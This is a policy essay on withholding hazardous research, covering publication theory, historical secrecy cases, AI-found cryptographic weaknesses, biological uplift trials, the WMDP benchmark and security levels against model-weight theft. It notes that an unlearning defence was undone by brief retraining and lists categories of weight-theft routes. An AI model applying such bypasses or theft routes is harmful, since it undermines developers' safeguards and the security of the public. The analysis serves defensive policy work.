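Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to decide which findings to withhold. Publishing a finding helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, if more people then work on a fix, and if a fix is possible and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

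The attackers who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Working code helps less skilled people, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Withholding code may therefore stop an amateur but barely slow down a government.

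Software flaws are usually best published after a short delay, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. The case for publishing instructions for enriching uranium is weaker still, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

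Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice.

This conclusion needs adjusting for AI safety research. A jailbreak of a closed model is much like a software flaw, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a jailbreak of one is more like the master-key problem. The framework also counts only effects on security, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories.

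Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every group can justify publishing by pointing to the others.

### The unilateralist's curse

Secrecy is also hard to maintain when every group means well. Suppose ten groups have each made the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group decides separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

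1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The groups together are about eight times as likely to release the finding as any one of them alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The group that publishes tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value.

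To bring the combined risk from 40% back down to 5%, each group would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5%. It would be easier for each group to wait until a second group also thought publishing was wise, which would reduce the risk to about 9%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups discuss the decision where they can. A group that can't should consider why the others have kept quiet, since they may have seen a danger that it missed. Under the "principle of conformity" in the paper's title, a group would go further and act as the others would, even if it still disagreed with them.

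The 40% figure is correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and hold the same views will often make the same mistake, which lowers the figure toward 5%. A group may not know that the other nine exist, especially if they are all keeping the discovery secret.

Giving every group a veto doesn't solve the problem. If publishing is the right choice and each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is again a 40% chance of the wrong outcome.

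### Fission papers, 1939–40

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, soon after the discovery that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, they could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested keeping such results out of the journals. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments in New York, reluctantly agreed.

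Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, reporting in March that fission releases neutrons and estimating in April how many. This one group's refusal ended the agreement, and Szilard and Fermi then published their own results. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi and his colleagues found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could help sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi agreed. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project chose heavy water, which was scarce, over graphite.

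If Fermi had published his measurement, Bothe would have had a strong reason to check his own. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because at least one other German physicist suspected the impurities, and the army may have decided that pure graphite cost too much. Still, the episode illustrates how secrecy can leave an error uncorrected, in this case an enemy's.

By mid-1940 American physicists had a more formal system, in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit, which advised authors whether to delay publication. Journals could print the original submission date when a paper appeared, so authors who waited still got credit for the discovery. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded from their absence that the Americans were working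 on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, which until then had been developed largely by governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that this would make its work harder. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse.

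One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978, the government had imposed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device.

Researchers were less free to refuse when their employer depended on the government. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online. The case is another example of the unilateralist's curse, though many cryptographers would say that Gilmore was right.

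### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early case in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

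OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the comparison. A software company can use a delay to write a patch, but a patch can't fix people's vulnerability to fake news.

Others soon reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had built his own version and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. About two months later, in August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same.

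The students showed that skilled people with access to computing power could copy GPT-2, but not that everyone who might misuse it could do so. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider the whole range of possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The delay may have stopped some of the less capable ones. But since nobody knows what would have happened without it, the lack of observed misuse is poor evidence that the delay worked.

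### MIRI and Conjecture

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, adopted a much broader policy of keeping its new research internal unless it specifically decided to release it. MIRI was looking for ways to build AI systems that people could understand and direct, and thought that some of its ideas might also help others build more powerful systems. It also wanted its researchers to follow their ideas without wondering at each step whether they could publish them.

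At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this research had made too little progress and that MIRI was looking for a new strategy. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication. It has not published most of the secret work, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or were promising but needed someone else to spot a mistake. Another team could spend years on the same approach without knowing MIRI had already tried it.

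Conjecture, a London company that Leahy co-founded, published a more selective policy in 2022. It classified projects as secret, private or public, and only named people could access a secret project. The policy was mainly about ideas that could speed up the development of powerful AI. Such a system lets researchers discuss most of their work and makes it clear who knows a secret, but the company still judges its own decisions.

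### Sharing among rivals

Sharing findings privately can preserve some outside checking. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Sharing findings within a forum of AI developers is most useful for findings such as jailbreaks, because a technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. The developers can fix their safeguards before the method becomes public. A rival's engineers may also notice that a supposed danger comes from a faulty test. However, university researchers, the public and developers outside the forum don't see what its members exchange, and the members share some commercial interests.

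### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had found weaknesses in current cryptography but would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries. They also did not name the affected algorithms. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They gave no reason for withholding the timelines, but a date might help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to make the same discovery.

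Anthropic had handled another cryptographic result very differently a few days earlier. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Anthropic showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it two weeks later.

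Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise researchers on how to disclose such advances, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the findings were published. The assessment concluded that the attack currently needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the same standards, which were already impractical, and recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards.

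Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can explain the difference. Publishing an impractical attack warns defenders and gives attackers little they can use. The withheld weaknesses affect systems that people rely on now, and replacing those systems is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. Defenders can also start this work without knowing how the attacks work. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA had told operators of the government's most sensitive networks which unapproved encryption methods to find and remove.

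The public has some outside confirmation that the findings are real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that there had been a new and valid discovery but declined to identify the algorithms. He said his agency had learned of it through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The government may therefore be classifying the same finding that the companies are withholding voluntarily.

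It is also debatable how voluntary the companies' secrecy is. The day after VandeHei reported the government's request for a pause in such research, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources also said the NSA was considering a right to see significant findings first and requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. In 1981 the agency asked only to see papers before publication, but these rules would also determine who could do the research. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding.

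### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that companies cite safety to justify keeping commercial secrets. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite one who suggested that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to create hype. They also warn that secrecy could give a few wealthy laboratories and countries too much control over AI. They propose processes and institutions that would make decisions legitimate and prevent laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy. Until those exist, one rough test is whether a company shares the finding with rivals that face the same danger, since a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to do so.

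An outsider who thinks a company is wrong to withhold a finding also has nowhere to appeal. Defenders of voluntary secrecy can point out that official appeals are slow, whereas a company can reverse its decision in a day and another laboratory remains free to publish. A formal committee could also review a company's decisions. These arguments are weaker when the government is behind the secrecy. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

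Secrecy also makes people repeat each other's work. The repetition is sometimes useful, because two teams that reach the same result independently have partly checked it. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, but they haven't said publicly whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, that would be good evidence that the results are correct. Repetition is more of a problem with failed research, because other teams don't know to avoid an idea that one team has abandoned in private.

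The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian made a more basic objection to the NSA's plans, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Secrecy can still be useful if it lasts until defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems, but replacing them may take too long. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is true of cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses early in 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing even their own systems.

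Soghoian's objection is stronger against the pause in research than against withholding the methods. A company can warn people about a weakness without revealing how to exploit it, but it has to do the research to find the weakness first. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of the sources. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for testing cryptography more, because testing strengthens it.

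## Studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AI companies publish more about biological weapons than about the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, but they withhold parts of this research too. Much of the research consists of uplift studies, which compare people who have access to an AI model with people who don't.

### How researchers build an uplift study

Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the attackers they are worried about. Hong and colleagues studied amateurs, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Anthropic has also tested biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

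The control group usually has access to the internet but not to chatbots. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. The Hong trial blocked AI tools on its network and on participants' devices, but four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools for help.

Participants may answer a set of questions, write a plan or do real laboratory work. Experts or instruments then score the results, and the experts ideally don't know which participants had access to a model. Companies often give participants a version of the model without its safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

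Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use harmless proxies. In the Hong trial, participants produced a virus that doesn't cause disease and makes cells glow green. The tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody could combine the results into anything harmful. In other studies, participants write a plan but never carry it out.

Every proxy differs from a real attack. Hong's participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, so a real attacker would face obstacles they didn't. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help, limits that a patient attacker might not have.

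### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers often use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in uplift studies, though it isn't an uplift study by itself. It has roughly 300 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, many of them with images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones.

Expert virologists averaged about 22%, even with internet access and questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI models, slightly above the experts' average. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58% on its own, according to Anthropic.

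Small differences in these scores mean little. When Anthropic recently updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

Large differences on written tests are real but easy to misread, because experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice in a laboratory may not know enough to ask such a question or to recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models that did so well on these tests helped their participants so little.

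### Anthropic's trials

In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report published with a new model), the control group's plans earned 25% of the available marks on average, and plans by people with Opus 4 earned 63%, an uplift (the ratio of the two scores) of about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can noticeably shift the average.

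The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The company wasn't sure that the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out. It also declined to describe the threats it had prioritised. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that publishing details might make attempts at misuse more likely. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and the concern is reasonable, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the trials tested the right thing.

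The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial with a harder task. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

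Anthropic reported that the protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The best protocol had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

The comparison between models is less reliable. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6 errors. They could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Either the extra day helped, or chance differences between groups of ten are about as large as the differences between models.

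Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The Hong trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, is the largest to test novices in a real laboratory. Very few people finished the core tasks, and those with AI models did no better than those without.

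The other results slightly favor the group with models. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the control group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

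The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate uplift. The researchers had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with AI access to finish, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but hardly any evidence against a moderate one.

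Hong and colleagues registered their main hypothesis before the trial and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They also published their code. Outsiders can therefore see, for example, that the team lowered the pass mark for making the virus after the trial ended but before learning the group assignments.

An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of its members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but a board with no ties to the industry would have been more reassuring.

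### Results from 2026

Company results became more worrying during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for helping people create new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

In September, the company reported on an exercise that used a defensive task as a proxy. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from those two teams, and the best of the other three beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they couldn't have done the task without the model. This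 suggests that a model can supply much of the specialist knowledge a team lacks, though every team included someone with advanced training in biology.

Testers outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that people still had to supply judgement.

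Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. By October 2026 the institute had found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

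The studies differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Study | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Method and average scores | Most questions and answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Method, combined scores, patterns in how people used the models | Operational detail and the questions from private tests |
| Anthropic's protocol trial | Group sizes, average numbers of critical errors, the threshold for concern | The full marking scheme and the protocols |
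| Hong and colleagues | Registered plans, analysis code, success rates for each task | Chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks |

### Which tiers apply

Most of this work is private, so the voluntary tier applies, but it can enter the other tiers in several ways.

Working with government partners is one way these studies can come under government secrecy rules. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. The centre now called CAISI chairs it, and the original members included the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. If one of these agencies writes test questions based on intelligence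 about a foreign weapons programme, the questions can be classified. Less sensitive material that a company produces for an agency could be controlled unclassified information (CUI).

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The company published a threat intelligence report on five cases. If an intelligence agency investigated one of the cases, it could classify its own file, but Anthropic's records of the conversations would generally stay outside the classification system.

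Whether export controls apply to material from an uplift study depends on its content. The Commerce Department's list includes technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, so a detailed protocol could need a licence before a foreign grader reads it, though an average score would not.

### How the makers of WMDP screened their questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public test of dangerous knowledge whose developers had to deal with the export rules. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) initially released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. They argued that companies' private tests were holding back research on making models safer.

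The questions cover topics close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as research that would come before a weapon or one component of an attack, but exclude that knowledge itself. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the information.

The screening had three stages. The team removed any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with ITAR and the EAR.

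The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the models. For these two models at least, the public questions were a good substitute for the private ones, so other researchers lost little by not seeing them.

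Publication also let other researchers find a weakness in the team's own work. Li and colleagues had developed a way to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which cut one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%). An automated attack that broke the original version of another model in under 50 steps still failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested a successor to this method and recovered most of the knowledge by briefly retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. They could do this because the questions, the method and the models were all public.

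### The H5N1 papers

The WMDP team screened its questions before releasing them. The best-known attempt to redact biology research after researchers had submitted it for publication went much less smoothly.

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH funded both. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died.

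Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Because the research was unclassified, the government could only ask the journals to omit those details. The journals were willing to consider doing so if officials found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in poultry.

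Officials had no such system and didn't manage to build one in time. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again in March, reviewed revised versions and reversed its position. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had by then explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many had believed. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the meeting had been set up to produce this result.

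The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, because EU rules control technology relating to dangerous pathogens. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest and got it in April. His employer challenged the requirement, but in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption for basic scientific research didn't cover the work. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether the exemption applied.

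The board's request came too late to keep much secret. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta, so other virologists knew that it was possible and roughly how he had done it. Redaction could protect only the details, and disease monitors needed those. The episode suggests that redacting a finished paper is practical only if few people need the missing parts and there is already a secure way to send them. The review's one clear benefit was that it corrected an exaggerated idea of the danger.

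Active Site avoided much of this trouble by consulting its advisory board on the trial's design and using a harmless virus, so its researchers had far less to redact when they published.

### US policy on dangerous biological research

The US government also tried to intervene earlier. In March 2012, on the day the board began its second review, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded. A broader version took effect on 6 May 2025.

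The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that called for its replacement. The order concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate, and required agencies to suspend funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

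The new policy was due within 120 days, in early September 2025, but the White House missed that deadline, as well as an earlier one for revising the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A year later, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked why the government hadn't already restricted dangerous gain-of-function work and described gaps in both sets of rules. This suggests that the lasting policy promised in the order was still not in place.

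The order has little direct effect on uplift studies. Volunteers in these studies answer questions or grow harmless viruses, which doesn't make a pathogen more dangerous, and the funding penalties don't affect companies that take no federal research money. The broader 2025 policy encourages but does not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens. But if the rules prevent a dangerous experiment, nobody has to decide whether to redact its results.

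### Grading biological data by hazard

Some researchers want to restrict the data from which AI models learn biology. Writing in *Science* in early 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads between people.

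A grading system is more precise than restricting a whole subject, which is what JASON objected to in broad lists of sensitive research. It is less useful for data that are already public. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without sequences from viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Because the model's weights are open, other researchers were able to restore some of the missing ability by training it further on public sequences from such viruses. Grading would therefore work best for unreleased data, and someone would have to assign the grade before the researchers published.

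### Should researchers publish their tests?

Besides keeping information from attackers, keeping test questions private makes the scores more reliable. Once questions and answers are online, AI companies may collect them as training data, and a model can then score well because it has memorized the answers. People can also cheat by looking them up. In the Zhang study, a few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

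But private tests can also be wrong for a long time. Anthropic dropped one set of computational biology tasks from its Mythos Preview report because of concerns about the instructions and the scoring. In September 2026 it said it would retire another test, which it had used for several models. That test asks models to design DNA that evades the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and its automatic scoring could pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that might. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, and it says the computational tasks played only a small part in its decisions. Still, outsiders who saw only the scores had little chance of finding either fault.

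A company could give critics much of what they need without helping an attacker. It could publish each participant's score, the control group's results and any changes to the marking, while keeping the questions and protocols private. These details matter most for small trials like Anthropic's, where one or two people could account for the difference between the groups. The company could also write a safer public test, as the WMDP team did, and check that it gives similar results to the private one.

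Some mistakes can be found only by reading the sensitive material. Rodriguez and colleagues needed chat transcripts and notebooks to show that bad advice had held back the novices in the Hong trial. Such records are sensitive because even a conversation about a harmless virus can teach methods that work on a dangerous one. Sharing them privately is a sensible compromise, but access then depends on whom the researchers trust. SecureBio and RAND, which carried out the reanalysis, had both helped with the original trial. A critic with no such connection might have found it much harder to get the transcripts.

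## Research on protecting model weights from theft

A published list of ways to steal model weights would help thieves as well as defenders, and thieves have the easier task because they need only one way in, while defenders have to block them all. A successful thief would also avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, whereas running a model of that generation cost less than a cent per thousand words.

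Researchers worry most about foreign intelligence services, which already know a great deal about theft. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a published list of attack methods would most help competent criminals, who could use a method but not devise it. Researchers can limit what these criminals learn by naming a category of attack without explaining how to carry it out.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

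Most later work starts from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 routes of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen login details, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of insiders.

RAND looked for a real case of each attack route. Where it found none, it still included the route if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said that attackers had used it in cases that never became public. Readers have to take the secret cases on trust, but omitting those routes would have been misleading, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

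The experts also rated how feasible each route was for five types of attacker. They agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about intelligence services. Eight routes were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that worried mainly about criminals might never have considered them.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each type of attacker. Each level includes the measures below it.

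| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Multi-factor logins and access records |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for anyone working with the weights; two independent layers of defence |
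| **SL4** | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how much data can leave; four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks; eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail.

Some of these measures come from the government's secrecy rules. At SL3, a company follows SP 800-171, the CUI standard, or something equivalent. At SL5, it gives weights the same protection as Top Secret intelligence, even if no official has classified them. The measures are not legally required, and RAND describes the levels as rough benchmarks.

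The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

### Work towards the fifth level

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. A non-profit project called the SL5 Task Force is trying to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

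In March 2026, the task force published a preliminary standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, and put the computers that directly handle the weights in a more restricted area of that network. The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. The draft concentrates on measures like these because buildings and specialised chips take years to plan. A company that already has these measures should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

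Thiergart and colleagues left some large questions open, partly because of "limited access to relevant information". They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect attacks hidden in training data, or whether long-distance connections between data centres can withstand attacks by a determined state.

The target date looks optimistic. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. That would mean 2031 at the earliest. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Still, the open question about vetting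 is a good reason to expect delays.

The techniques and know-how behind AI progress are also worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's five security levels to cover them and identified 44 routes of attack. A company can lock weights in a few places, but its researchers remember techniques and discuss them informally. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only part of the whole. At the highest security levels, companies might also restrict researchers' travel and communication.

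These measures can hinder safety research. RAND warned that popular software for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, gives users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet the SL3 restrictions. Researchers would need new tools or an isolated network. The problem with compartmentalisation is harder to work around. People who each know only part of a system may not notice a mistake in how the parts fit together.

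### The June 2026 memorandum and other government guidance

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about speeding up the use of AI in military and intelligence work. It never mentions model weights, but it directs agencies to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, stronger data centre security and research that companies can't do alone. Gekker and colleagues recommended much the same a month later.

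The memorandum also calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including AI facilities with "the appropriate high security requirements" and a test range. These facilities are for the government's own work, so companies wouldn't necessarily get a safer place to keep their commercial models.

Another section requires officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help agencies with national security problems. Some of them might make good external reviewers, but the reserve's stated purpose is to support federal efforts, not to check them. The text doesn't specify who could join or whether members would need security clearances.

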